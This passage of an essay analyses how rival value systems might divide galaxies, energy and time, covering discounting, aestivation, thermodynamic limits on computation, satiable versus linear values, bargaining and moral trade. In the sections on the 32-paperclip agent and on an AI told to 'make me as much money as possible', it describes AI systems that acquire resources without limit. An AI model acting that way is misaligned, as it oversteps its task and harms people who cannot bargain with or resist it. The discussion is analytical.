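Both sides gain if the impatient side sells its later units for anything between 5 and 50 units now. The patient side values this century's energy as much as the next century's, so it could get close to 100% only if the later era were much longer or more productive than the early one.

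The patient side also takes most of the risk, because it hands over its share immediately and waits a century for delivery. By then the impatient side will have used what it received and would be better off keeping the energy it owes. A trade between centuries would need something like the iron-clad contracts that Forethought suggests superintelligence could make possible.

Over shorter periods, people seem to take turns in this way without much difficulty. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people play repeated coordination games in which the players discounted the future at different rates. The more impatient players got higher payoffs first, and even small differences in discounting made coordination failures significantly rarer.

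### Paying for the same thing at different speeds

Two value systems can also want the same thing and disagree only about when. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), the economist Philip Trammell models funders who all support one public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. Trammell says the less patient funders also have a "first-mover advantage".

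A made-up example shows how that advantage can arise. Two funders support a nature reserve for three years and earn no interest on their savings. The impatient funder has 70 units of money and gives the years weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The patient funder has 50 units and weights the years equally. Each values a year's funding by its logarithm, so doubling it is worth the same whatever the starting amount.

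| Total funding | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient funder's ideal | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Impatient funder's ideal | 69 | 34 | 17 |
| Both commit to a plan at the same time | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Impatient funder spends everything in year 1 | 70 | 25 | 25 |

If both funders commit at the same time, the impatient funder pays 60 in the first year and 10 in the second, and the patient funder pays for the rest. But the impatient funder does better by spending all 70 in the first year. The patient funder then splits 50 evenly between the remaining two years. The impatient funder has withdrawn 10 from the second year, but funding that year falls by only 5 because the patient funder replaces the other 5 with money meant for the third year.

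In an earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) considers how a patient funder should respond. The best plan is often to invest everything until the fund is large enough to subsidise later spending by the less patient funders, so that total spending follows the patient funder's preferred schedule. The smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the more they gain, proportionally, from acting on their own time preference, without any upper limit. One reason is that impatient funders leave very little for the distant future, so even a small sum saved until then makes a large difference. Laws that force charities to spend a minimum amount each year could therefore prevent a small, patient funder from achieving most of what they otherwise might.

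The impatient funder has an advantage only if both funders value the same reserve. A paperclip-maker that spent its budget early couldn't expect a patient staple-maker to pay for more paperclips.

### Fuel and starlight

The energy from the collectors arrives at a fixed rate, but people can burn fuel whenever they like. Suppose the two sides have 1,000 tonnes of fuel, and both have linear values apart from the discounting. If the impatient side burns x tonnes now, the patient side has 1,000 − x left, so their frontier is a straight line, as it was for the hundred identical galaxies. Their different time preferences give them nothing to trade, because the impatient side would burn its share immediately and have no later fuel to sell.

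Better technology in the future doesn't change this. If a tonne of fuel will eventually do m times as much as it does now, the patient side could achieve 1,000m with all the fuel and (1,000 − x)m with what remains. So it gets (1,000 − x)/1,000 of its best result, whatever the value of m.

Starlight is more like the energy from the collectors, because stars shine whether or not anyone uses their light. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much a civilisation loses by arriving late to collect it. It assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives,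 or about 10^29 per second. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

If the stars remain useful for a billion years, a century's delay loses only one ten-millionth of what is possible. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about whether humanity ever settles space than about when. He estimates that raising the chance of success by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, about 30 million galaxies would pass out of reach in that time, but this adds only about 0.2% to the loss.

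People who care mainly about those already alive can't accept such a delay. Bostrom points out that their best hope of a vast benefit is that technology advances fast enough to keep present people alive until space settlement begins. They would have to weigh that hope against the risk that haste causes a catastrophe, while total utilitarians should always choose safety. Dividing galaxies between the two groups would not settle this disagreement, because everyone alive faces the same risk from new technology.

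People who live on starlight in an early era may take almost nothing from those who come later, since the light would have gone into empty space anyway. Later people lose only if they would otherwise have collected the light or stopped the stars from burning. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, too little to justify collecting the light or stopping the star from burning if people can eventually turn the rest of the mass into energy. If fusion were the best way they ever had to turn matter into energy, this light would be roughly a tenth of all the energy they could get from the star.

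### Waiting for a colder universe

Bostrom also cites an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that at least 10^46 potential lives are lost in our supercluster with each century of delay. Fifteen years after making that estimate, Ćirković joined Sandberg and Armstrong in arguing that a civilisation might do best to leave most of its energy unused for over a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot summer.

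Landauer's principle says that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The universe's background radiation is now at about 2.7 K and cools exponentially as the universe expands. Its minimum temperature is about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, set by the faint radiation that an accelerating universe itself produces. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will reach this minimum in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it does today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than the mass of the entire observable universe could now.

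The civilisation would gain little by starting partway through the wait, because energy used early yields exponentially less computation. The full gain of 10^30 is hard to reach for two practical reasons. First, the background will cool to about 10^-8 K in around 270 billion years, and below that temperature errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling rather than heat. That might be a sensible time to start, but the gain would then be only about 270 million. Second, a working computer warms itself. A civilisation as large as a supercluster that used only one watt would still be at about 3 × 10^-11 K. Total erasures rise only as the fourth root of the reduction in power, so doubling them requires cutting power to a sixteenth. At the lowest possible temperature, the civilisation would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

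Even the full gain justifies the wait only for someone who barely discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a 10^30-fold gain would justify waiting about 6,900 years. Waiting 1.4 trillion years would require a rate below about one part in 20 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an advanced civilisation could hibernate, so that the wait would seem to take no time. This reply works only for people who discount by experienced time rather than calendar time.

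If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a patient value system that wants computation has little reason to compute during the first trillion years. It could let other people live on planets and use starlight in the meantime, as long as they left the matter for later. It would still conflict with an impatient one over stored fuel, because each joule would give the patient side 10^30 times as much computation later as it would give the impatient side now. The patient side couldn't offer some of that later computation in exchange for the fuel, because it would arrive over a trillion years too late to interest the other side.

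The early inhabitants might not have much freedom either. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilisation to leave machines to guard against anything that would reduce the value of its territory. The machines might, for example, ban others from launching self-copying probes and stop the civilisation's own members from starting early.

### One bit at any temperature

Bennett and colleagues dispute the reason for waiting, arguing that the heat from erasing a bit doesn't have to go into the sky. Today's universe is full of things at different temperatures, and one bit of negentropy in those differences erases one bit of error however warm the sky is, so nobody gets more from them by waiting. Sandberg agreed that their summary of the argument for waiting was fair.

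Waiting pays only once a civilisation has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent any process that wastes negentropy. That matter must also have reached equilibrium, with no internal differences left to exploit. From then on, the only remaining difference is between the matter and the sky. If the matter has a constant heat capacity C and a temperature T_R, and the sky is at T, the civilisation can erase at most

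N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits before the matter has cooled to the temperature of the sky.

At that stage, acting too early greatly reduces the number of bits the civilisation can erase. Suppose it lets its matter cool to the sky's present temperature, then uses each further drop in the sky's temperature as it happens. Halving the size of the drops doubles their number but quarters the number of bits it can erase at each, so the total halves. If the civilisation reacts continuously, it can erase no more bits after the initial cooling. If it instead keeps its matter warm until the sky is coldest, the number of bits it can erase is roughly inversely proportional to the sky's lowest temperature.

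The two buckets of water described earlier, one at 87 °C and one at 7 °C, illustrate this for two eras. The table applies the formula to them, assuming perfect insulation and, as a rough approximation, a constant heat capacity for water.

| Source of negentropy | Bits it can erase |
|---|---|
| The difference between the two buckets | 7 × 10^24 |
| Both buckets at 47 °C, against today's sky | about 10^29 |
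| Both buckets at 47 °C, against the coldest sky | about 10^59 |

An early era could use the temperature difference between the buckets and leave the water at 47 °C for a later era, which would lose almost nothing. The same matter can therefore serve both eras if the early one keeps its waste heat. However, the early era could erase roughly ten thousand times as many bits by also letting the water cool against today's sky, which would destroy nearly everything the later era could have had.

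Bennett and colleagues suggest a way round this. A civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container, put its waste heat there, and recover the heat later. It could repeat this for as long as it had matter to build containers. To absorb the heat from the two buckets while warming by about half a degree, a container would need about three times the volume of the Moon.

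This gives a patient value system a further reason to control as much matter as possible, even matter that has no negentropy of its own. The patient side therefore loses more by giving away an early era than it would if it could sleep through it. Ordinary life on a warm planet constantly releases heat into space, where nobody can recover it. One galaxy of such planets is a small loss to the patient side, but a whole era in which everyone lived that way might not be.

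The same reasoning applies to galaxy-sized art projects, whose makers also gain nothing by waiting until they have met both conditions.

The one-for-one exchange of negentropy for erased bits follows from basic thermodynamics, and it seriously weakens the case for doing nothing today. Predictions about the far future are less certain. Bennett and colleagues assume the sky can absorb unlimited heat, although its radiation will become extremely thin. They warn that a more realistic model might overturn both their conclusions and those they criticise. They also leave open how well anyone could insulate matter for so long.

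### Why impatient agents may keep expanding

A discounting agent might seem bound to leave the later eras to others, since its territory can grow only as a power of time, while the discount grows exponentially. But, as Bostrom points out, it discounts the cost of a later probe along with the return. Suppose that in year t the agent can spend K on a probe that returns resources R after a further L years. If δ is the discount factor for one year, the present value of the launch is

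δ^t × (δ^L R − K)

The date affects only the factor in front, which is always positive, so a probe worth launching today is worth launching at any later date.

An impatient side may care almost nothing today about who owns a star in 100 million years, and might sell its claim for very little. But when that time comes, it will have as much reason to want that star as it now has to want the nearest one, so a patient neighbour can't count on it to lose interest.

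The delay L does matter, however, because it can lead value systems to seek resources in different places. At 1% a year, a return after ten years keeps about 90% of its value, so the agent may well expand from star to star. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and waiting that long would shrink the return by a factor with more than 10,000 digits, so no payoff could justify the probe. An agent that discounts by the calendar at about this rate might compete for every star in the Milky Way and still leave all the large galaxies beyond it to patient value systems.

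### Dividing the cosmos by era

An appendix to *Stratified Utopia* considers giving the first million years to mundane values and all later time to exotic ones, which would then take control everywhere, including on Earth. The author prefers a division by place, mainly because of the handover, when someone would have to tell the people then alive that they were about to become hedonium. Nobody would ever have to leave if exotic values were limited to distant galaxies.

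People in the first era might object long before the deadline. The author says that his own mundane values don't require ever more resources but extend into the distant future. He wants his descendants to go on living well and sacred sites to survive, so a promise that lasts only a million years is not enough. Someone who really discounted at 1% a year would hardly care what happened to their descendants in a million years. But a person can want only a modest amount at any one time and still want it to continue indefinitely, and an early era would not be a good substitute for a permanent home for that person.

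The author also argues that human government has clear precedents for borders in space but not for borders in time. This objection is weaker, since Britain held most of Hong Kong's land on a 99-year lease and gave it back in 1997. But the residents didn't have to die when the lease ended, and China was strong enough to insist on the return. People who had controlled everything for a million years might refuse to hand it over.

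The exotic side would also usually do better if the two sides divided resources by place rather than by time. If it couldn't launch any probes during the first era, it would lose the chance to reach about three million galaxies, whereas letting the other side keep the Milky Way permanently would mean giving up only one.

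## How much each value system wants, and whether that changes

Dividing the universe by place or by era works best when one side can get nearly everything it wants from a small part of the total. But a side can want little regardless of where or when it wants it. Even if all galaxies were identical and everyone wanted them at the same time, a satiable value system and a linear one could share them with little loss, while two linear ones could not.

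### From a small appetite to an unlimited one

Suppose there are 10,000 identical galaxies. One side has a linear value. The other side's value rises quickly at first and then levels off. With r galaxies it achieves this fraction of its ideal:

r / (r + k)

Here k is the number of galaxies that takes a value system halfway to its maximum. If k is 1, one galaxy takes it to 50% of that maximum, nine to 90% and 99 to 99%.

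Score each side against the result it could reach with all 10,000 galaxies, and look for the division with the highest combined score, as for the home-planet agent. With N galaxies in total, the second side receives

r = k(√(1 + N/k) − 1)

and the two sides then have equal scores.

| Galaxies that take the second side halfway (k) | Galaxies it receives | Score of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
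| 10 | 306 | 97% |
| 100 | 905 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2,317 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 4,142 | 59% |
| No limit (linear) | 5,000 | 50% |

In the last row, every division has the same combined score, and the table shows the equal split. The first row is the split that *Stratified Utopia* defends as fair, with 1% of the cosmos for mundane values and 99% for exotic ones. The essay relies on the two sides wanting different places, but the arithmetic holds even if they don't.

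The calculation doesn't depend on what the two sides want to make. In the last row, they would compete for every galaxy even if one wanted ice sculptures and the other wanted simulated games of chess. The two sides in the first row would hardly compete, even if they wanted much the same thing. Some views need only a small share of the resources to be satisfied, so Forethought recommends giving them that share.

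The result depends on the ratio of N to k, so having fewer resources has the same effect as wanting more. If alien civilisations left us only ten galaxies, a side with k equal to 1 could expect 77% from the best compromise instead of 99%.

An upper limit on value does not guarantee that a view can be satisfied with few resources either. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) points out that many views with an upper limit apply it to the universe as a whole, including whatever aliens have achieved beyond our reach. Suppose we apply the formula above this way, with k equal to 1, and aliens have already achieved a million times what we could with all 10,000 galaxies. Our first 5,000 galaxies would then add only about a millionth more value than our last 5,000, so in any bargain over the galaxies we can reach, the view behaves like a linear value.

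A value is satiable in practice only if its limit applies to something much smaller, such as the difference humanity makes or the lives of a few people. MacAskill describes someone who thinks things are about as good as they can get if their friends and family live well and the future isn't terrible. That person would leave almost all resources to others.

Some apparently linear values might also level off. A utilitarian who thought it possible to create an infinite amount of value might care mainly about the chance of doing so. People would try the most promising methods first, so every additional galaxy would still raise that chance, but by less and less.

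### Why two linear values have so little to trade

If two value systems are linear in resources and don't discount the future, their holders gain nothing by trading identical galaxies. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay on compromise, call mutual gains between such views "especially unlikely". The holders could still gain from a hybrid good that both value, such as a society that is both blissful and wise.

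Suppose a galaxy of the hybrid good gives each side a fraction h of what it would get from a galaxy devoted to its own aims. If two sides have 5,000 galaxies each, each side gets 5,000 galaxies' worth of value if they work separately, or 10,000h if both use all their galaxies for the hybrid. They gain only if h is more than 1/2, and even a perfect hybrid would only double their results. With 100 parties, the gain could be up to a hundredfold, but getting close to that would require one good that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards. Forethought's 2026 article on moral public goods expresses doubt that such a good usually exists.

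MacAskill gives a reason to expect h to be small. For a linear value system that adds up what happens in each region, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. He thinks nearly all other arrangements would produce far less. He cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of their experiences are weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy. But there are so many possible arrangements that two different standards would probably not rank the same one highest, and a compromise between the two top-ranked arrangements could easily be worth little by either standard.

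### Similar aims or shared inputs?

In the essay, Annie and Bob worship different deities, and Claudia is an environmentalist. Annie and Bob have less to trade with each other than either has with Claudia. This could be because Annie and Bob have similar aims or because they need the same things. We can test which by changing what each person needs while keeping their aims fixed.

Suppose any two of the three people split 100 hectares of hilltop and 100 hectares of woodland, so that each owns 50 hectares of each kind. A hectare of the kind a person needs is worth 10 to them, and a hectare of the other kind is worth 1. Each person's land is initially worth 50 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 550 to them.

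| Pair | Land they need | Each before trade | Each after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie and Bob | Both need hilltops | 550 | 550 |
| Annie and Claudia | Hilltops and woodland | 550 | 1,000 |
| Annie and Claudia, if Claudia's rare plants grow on hilltops | Both need hilltops | 550 | 550 |
| Annie and Bob, if Bob's deity requires sacred groves | Hilltops and woodland | 550 | 1,000 |

The gains from exchange depend on the land, not on people's aims. People with similar aims often need the same inputs, so similar aims are a rough sign of rivalry but not its cause.

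Forethought instead explains that Annie and Bob agree no hybrid activity can worship two deities at once, and this does depend on their aims. If Claudia's plants grow on hilltops, Annie could build small temples among them. If this preserved 80% of the land's value to each of them, and they shared the woodland in the same way, Annie and Claudia would each have 880. But Annie and Bob can't share a temple if they both believe that an act of worship can honour only one deity.

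Even so, the obstacle to sharing is that their aims exclude each other, not that their aims are alike. Two people who love the same music can share a concert hall. But Claudia might be as hard to share with as Bob if she thinks any building spoils a hill.

### A million people who want more of themselves

Forethought's 2026 article illustrates the same point with people who are more alike than Annie and Bob. A million people each own a distant galaxy and want to fill it with simulations of themselves. Each values these simulations linearly and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else.

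Suppose a million people each own one galaxy and each want "more of me". They rank outcomes in a million different ways, even though they describe their goal in the same words, because "me" refers to a different person each time. Anyone who took over a neighbour's galaxy would double their own result and leave the neighbour with nothing. If they all keep to their own galaxies, each gets a millionth of what they could get from owning every galaxy. They can't improve on this by exchanging galaxies, but they could all gain by making something that each of them values a little.

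A million people who want as much happiness as possible, and don't mind whose it is or who creates it, wouldn't need to compete if they agreed on what happiness is. They would rank outcomes the same way, so it wouldn't matter which of them owned which galaxy. People who each want only a thousand simulations of themselves wouldn't need to compete either, because one galaxy would have plenty of room. The galaxy owners are rivals because each wants an unlimited amount of something that only they value.

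### Thirty-two paperclips

Sharing resources with a value system that wants a limited amount is easy only if its wants stay limited. Bostrom describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. It might keep acquiring resources to check the paperclips, because each further check makes it slightly more probable that it has succeeded. Bostrom says this holds only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility.

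Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Once the agent has made the clips, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong with them. Each check, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check then adds 0.0009 to the agent's expected utility, the second adds 0.00009, and the tenth adds less than a trillionth. If checks have no downside, the agent still does better to run an eleventh.

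An agent that loses any value with each check, however little, eventually stops checking. If each check loses a billionth of the value of success, the agent runs six checks. If the loss per check is a million times smaller, it runs twelve.

This assumes that every check uses the same amount of resources, but rare faults may be harder to find. Suppose the first check uses one unit of resources, each later check uses ten times as much as the one before, and the agent gives up a billionth of the value of success for each unit it uses. The agent then runs three checks and uses 111 units. If it gives up only a millionth as much per unit, it runs six checks and uses 111,111 units, which is only about a thousand times as many.

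This agent cares only about its clips, so using up a star doesn't count against a plan in its ranking. Its designers could change that by adding a small penalty for resources used. Danger can have the same effect. If each new check required a probe with a one-in-a-billion chance of provoking someone to destroy the clips, the agent would stop checking at the same point as it would with a penalty of one billionth per check. A neighbour with a linear value could also discourage expansion by offering to inspect the clips if the agent left it the stars. The agent would then lose a good inspector by taking them.

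If nothing of this kind restrains the agent, it will take whatever it can. It still gets 99.9% of what it wants from a short length of wire, so its value is satiable by the definition used here. The rest of the universe can add at most the remaining 0.1%. An agent like this is dangerous to people who can't bargain with it or resist it, but anyone who can should be able to settle with it by giving it few resources.

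### What people want when they are rich

Unlike the paperclip agent, most people want several things, and some of those wants run out much sooner than others. MacAskill represents this with a quasilinear utility function, f(x) + y, in which extra units of x matter less and less, while each unit of y is worth as much as the last. Forethought gives an example with numbers. Leaving out a tiny term for goods that everyone values, it is

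U = √x + 0.025y

Here x is the dollars someone spends on basics such as food and shelter, and y is the dollars they spend on simulations of themselves. Another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their utility, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. This person therefore spends the first $400 on basics and everything else on simulations. They spend none of a $400 budget on simulations, 96% of a $10,000 budget, and 99.96% of a $1 million budget.

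Their ranking doesn't change. Anyone who watched them spend their first $400 would have thought they cared only about food and shelter, and might have expected them to leave distant galaxies to others.

Forethought expects that after advanced AI automates the economy, the people who make the important decisions will be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. If they have any linear preferences, those preferences will determine what happens to nearly everything they own. Linear preferences can be selfish. Some people might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, and others might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves.

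How rich people already spend their money is some evidence against this. By the essay's estimate, the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people spend mostly on altruistic aims. It is weaker evidence about linear preferences in general, which can be entirely selfish.

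A better reason for doubt is that people seem to give a fixed share of their income to causes they care about, and rarely give a much larger share when they learn that a charity does more good than they thought. Forethought suggests that such a person may have preferences that always divide spending in the same proportions. One example is

U = 0.94 ln x + 0.06 ln y

Someone with this utility function spends 94% on x and 6% on y at any income, so they never turn to a single linear aim. They also never have enough of anything, because each doubling of their resources adds the same amount to U. They are harder to satisfy than the 32-paperclip agent and easier to compromise with than the galaxy owners.

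People with linear values might also come to own most of the universe without anyone changing their mind. Forethought expects people with less than linear preferences to trade away most of what they own, because they would rather have guaranteed resources near Earth than a larger amount of distant ones that aliens may already occupy. The epilogue of *AI 2040*, a scenario of how AI might develop, also has people selling their claims on space. One reader doubts that people with only a mild interest in their share would sell it, or that they could, since giving everyone about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market with capital. With 20 billion galaxies, that is about two each, and a buyer may have little to offer someone who owns two galaxies. If they do sell, both sides of each sale get what they want, and the remaining competition is among the buyers.

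### The date of the bargain

If wealth brings out linear preferences, the result of a bargain depends on when people make it. Forethought makes this point about Nash bargaining, the rule that chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains.

Suppose a woman assigns 100 points to a good life, which takes less than one galaxy, and 0.001 points to each galaxy beyond the first. A man values galaxies linearly, at one point each. They have 10,000 galaxies to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The rule gives her one galaxy and him the other 9,999, because a second galaxy would raise her gain by only 0.001% and lower his by 0.01%, which would reduce the product of their gains. She gets 91% of the points she would get from having all 10,000 galaxies, and he gets 99.99% of his.

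Now suppose they wait until she is rich. She already has her galaxy and will keep it whether or not they agree, so only further galaxies count as gains, and she values those linearly. The rule divides the remaining 9,999 equally. She cares very little about each one, but this doesn't affect the split, because multiplying all of one side's gains by the same number doesn't change which agreement gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. She now gets 95% of her best result, and he gets 50%.

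His loss is much larger than her gain, but she has a reason to wait if she expects to be rich anyway. He should try to reach an agreement while she still needs something from him.

Another reason to bargain early, according to MacAskill, is that nobody yet knows what they would want after careful reflection. People might now agree to a widely accepted way of reflecting and promise to follow the result. They may be less willing once they know what they would gain or lose.

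An early bargain also makes early inequality last. In *AI 2040*'s epilogue, permanent property rights over cosmic resources reflect how wealth was distributed before artificial general intelligence. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, argues that we shouldn't accept this as a default, even though the people at the bottom would be rich by today's standards. People who expect to be poor when the bargain takes place have good reason to oppose making it early, whatever they value.

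### Do different wants last?

*Stratified Utopia* estimates a 45% chance that mundane and exotic values will still want different resources when those resources are divided.

Rival value systems are more likely to want different resources if people act early. People might allocate the universe as soon as they have self-copying probes, before those with mundane values come to want more. They might also deliberately lock in their current values to avoid later competing for galaxies they don't care about now.

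The essay also suggests that if mundane values become more ambitious, exotic ones might do so at the same rate, keeping the gap between them constant. That would not help much, because a linear value already has a use for every galaxy and so cannot become more ambitious. In the table of 10,000 galaxies, if the mundane side's k rises from 1 to 1,000, the best compromise falls from 99% each to 77%, whatever happens to the exotic side.

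The author takes his own feelings as some evidence that mundane values are modest. When he imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than he thought, the part of him that likes weekend parties is no happier. He admits that this reaction may be unreliable, because he is thinking about the universe in the abstract and might feel differently about a concrete decision over distant resources.

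Reflection could change what people want in two ways. First, it could drive their aims apart. Forethought suggests that people who have reflected very little may have similar aims now but diverge much further as they reflect more. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill thinks they are extremely unlikely to agree.

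Second, reflection could make people's appetites more alike by making their values linear. Forethought mentions one argument that might persuade them. The value of doing good today doesn't seem like it should depend on how much good there is in distant galaxies or was in the distant past. Among views about population that meet some standard technical conditions, only those linear in the number of people, at a given level of wellbeing, avoid this dependence. *Stratified Utopia* adds that people who learn a great deal of physics from superintelligent AI may stop thinking of "here" and "now" as special and come to care about digital minds as much as biological ones. If both changes happened, people would disagree more about what to do with a galaxy, and more of them would want every galaxy.

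Many people may refuse to let ethical reflection change their values. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that after years of reflection they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight, and would spend the money on something else. Most people would buy the present anyway. *Stratified Utopia* predicts that this resistance will keep values separate, because someone who wants to protect their family has reason to reject any process of reflection that would weaken that wish, while people with exotic values are more willing to follow an argument to any conclusion. This seems to me the most robust reason to expect mundane values to stay modest, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting early.

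People can also set off a competition for resources while their own wants stay modest. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent to "make me as much money as possible". The person might be content with a house and a garden, but the instruction sets no limit, so the agent would have a use for distant galaxies. (Competition for status could have a similar effect.) In the AI example, people's values are still compatible and only their agents clash, so better instructions would end the conflict.

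Competition could change which values survive, even if nobody reflects on them. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *Long Views Are Coming*, published on Overcoming Bias. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to plan a year ahead, and today's organisations can manage modest plans for a few years. Hanson expects competition to keep selecting for longer views until those who take them dominate, and he calls the date when this happens "Long View Day".

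Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Impatient people spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 1%, while patient people spend 1%, so theirs grows by 4%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they have about 16% after a century, 78% after two centuries and 98.5% after three.

A patient person can want a modest amount forever, so patience doesn't imply a linear appetite. But in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that planning further ahead leaves people less free to pursue what they want. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art all day without working or eating. Someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living, and a nation that wants to prosper for a century has to keep up with its rivals' savings and birth rates. On this view, even patient people with modest aims might have to gather resources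 just to keep what they have.

Forethought notes that patient values won't have time to win this way if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last. In the example above, a division after one century would still leave impatient people with 84% of the wealth.

The 45% is one of four estimates that the author of *Stratified Utopia* multiplies together. He gives 75% to efficient allocation, 50% to mundane and exotic values having comparable influence, 45% to their still wanting different resources, and 30% to the division lasting:

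0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05

He calls this a naive multiplication and says he could easily change his mind. In reply to a critic, he gives a range of 5–10%. The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. An early and binding allocation would make it more likely both that the two sides still want different resources and that the division lasts. If the division had a 60% chance of lasting given the other three premises, the result would be about 10%.

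The remaining 90% or 95% includes futures in which humanity dies out or one value system controls everything, so not all of it is rivalry. But the author's lowest figure is for the division lasting, and a change in how much people want is one of the things that could end it. Someone whose values became linear a thousand years after the division would want the galaxies they had given up.

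## Conflicts that separate resources do not remove

Suppose the division lasts, and each side has its own galaxies and no use for the other's. The two sides still conflict if one thinks what the other does with its galaxies is bad. Even if neither minds, each has to reach its galaxies before anyone else does and then hold them. Both may need the same fuel, machines and nearby matter to do that, whatever they want the galaxies for.

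### When more room makes things worse

Suppose Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists split the galaxies equally. The ecologists fill theirs with wildlife, and the welfarists leave theirs empty, because all they want is less suffering. A galaxy of wildlife is worth 1 to the ecologists and −1 to the welfarists.

The welfarists end up at −1 if there are two galaxies in total, −50 if there are 100, and −10 billion if there are 20 billion. The best they can do with their own share is 0, however large it is, so by the test for rivalry the two sides don't compete. Yet the welfarists would prefer the universe with two galaxies to either larger one.

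More galaxies can help if the welfarists also want to use some themselves. If they value a galaxy of happy minds at h and a galaxy used by the other side at −1, an equal split of N galaxies is worth (h − 1) × N/2 to them. This rises with N only if h is greater than 1. Forethought points out that on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, so h could easily be less than 1.

A reader of *Stratified Utopia* called the ideal worlds of nature-lovers and of people who object to wild suffering "mutually net negative", since nature-lovers may see life in an environment run entirely by AI as a kind of torture. The author replied that people who object to wild suffering care mostly about places far from Earth. That reduces the conflict only if the nature-lovers stay on one planet. If they want galaxies too, concern for distant places makes the conflict worse.

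The essay also proposes firewalls to stop people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life doesn't come to seem trivial. These might spare people some distress, but a welfarist would still object to the suffering, whether or not people knew about it.

### What opposed sides can agree on

If two rankings were exact opposites, anything that helped one side would hurt the other, and they would have nothing to discuss. The ecologists and welfarists are not that far apart, which is why Tomasik's compromise is worth 60 to each side, against 50 from an even fight. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals but keep some of every species. They might also add robot animals that stop feeling anything when a predator eats them, or simulated wildlife that leaves out the computations for suffering.Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with a curve. If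 the welfarists get W out of 100, the ecologists get

100 − W²/100

The first 50 points for the welfarists therefore take only 25 from the ecologists, and the next 50 take 75. If each side were equally likely to win a fight, Nash bargaining on this curve would give the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists would win four times out of five, Tomasik calculates about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists, compared with 20 and 80 from fighting.

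Factions can also trade resources for changes in how others behave. Tomasik imagines factions that run learning programs that suffer. Negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, could give these factions stars and planets in return for using harmless programs. Suppose switching would cut the output of a faction with 50 galaxies by 2%. The negative utilitarians could end the suffering in all 50 by giving the faction slightly more than one galaxy to make up the loss. Forethought warns that caring about what happens elsewhere also exposes a faction to extortion, because a neighbour could demand resources by threatening to mistreat animals in its own region.

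Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think the world is a better place or their obligations are better satisfied. Tomasik quotes an earlier proposal by Ord that charities for and against gun control take the parts of their budgets that offset each other and give that money to a cause both support. The two sides would remain as opposed as before, but they would no longer spend that money working against each other.

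Some people will refuse such deals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Tomasik cites, is glad to know there are predators in his woods even if he never sees them, and would be less satisfied with robots in their place. People with sacred values can become more stubborn when someone offers them money, though they seem more willing to trade one sacred thing for another.

### Checking a promise from another galaxy

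Even after signing an agreement and moving apart, the welfarists need to know whether the ecologists are keeping to it. Two groups that were indifferent to what the other did could separate without any further contact.

Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. Representatives would travel there as radio signals. The journey from the farthest galaxies would take 55 million years, and decisions would take as long to get back. He estimates that there would be time for about 10,000 such rounds before the expansion of space separated the members, though he ignores the expansion that would happen during them. The congress could send inspectors, but a galaxy that had broken the agreement could destroy them, and it isn't clear how anyone would prove what had happened.

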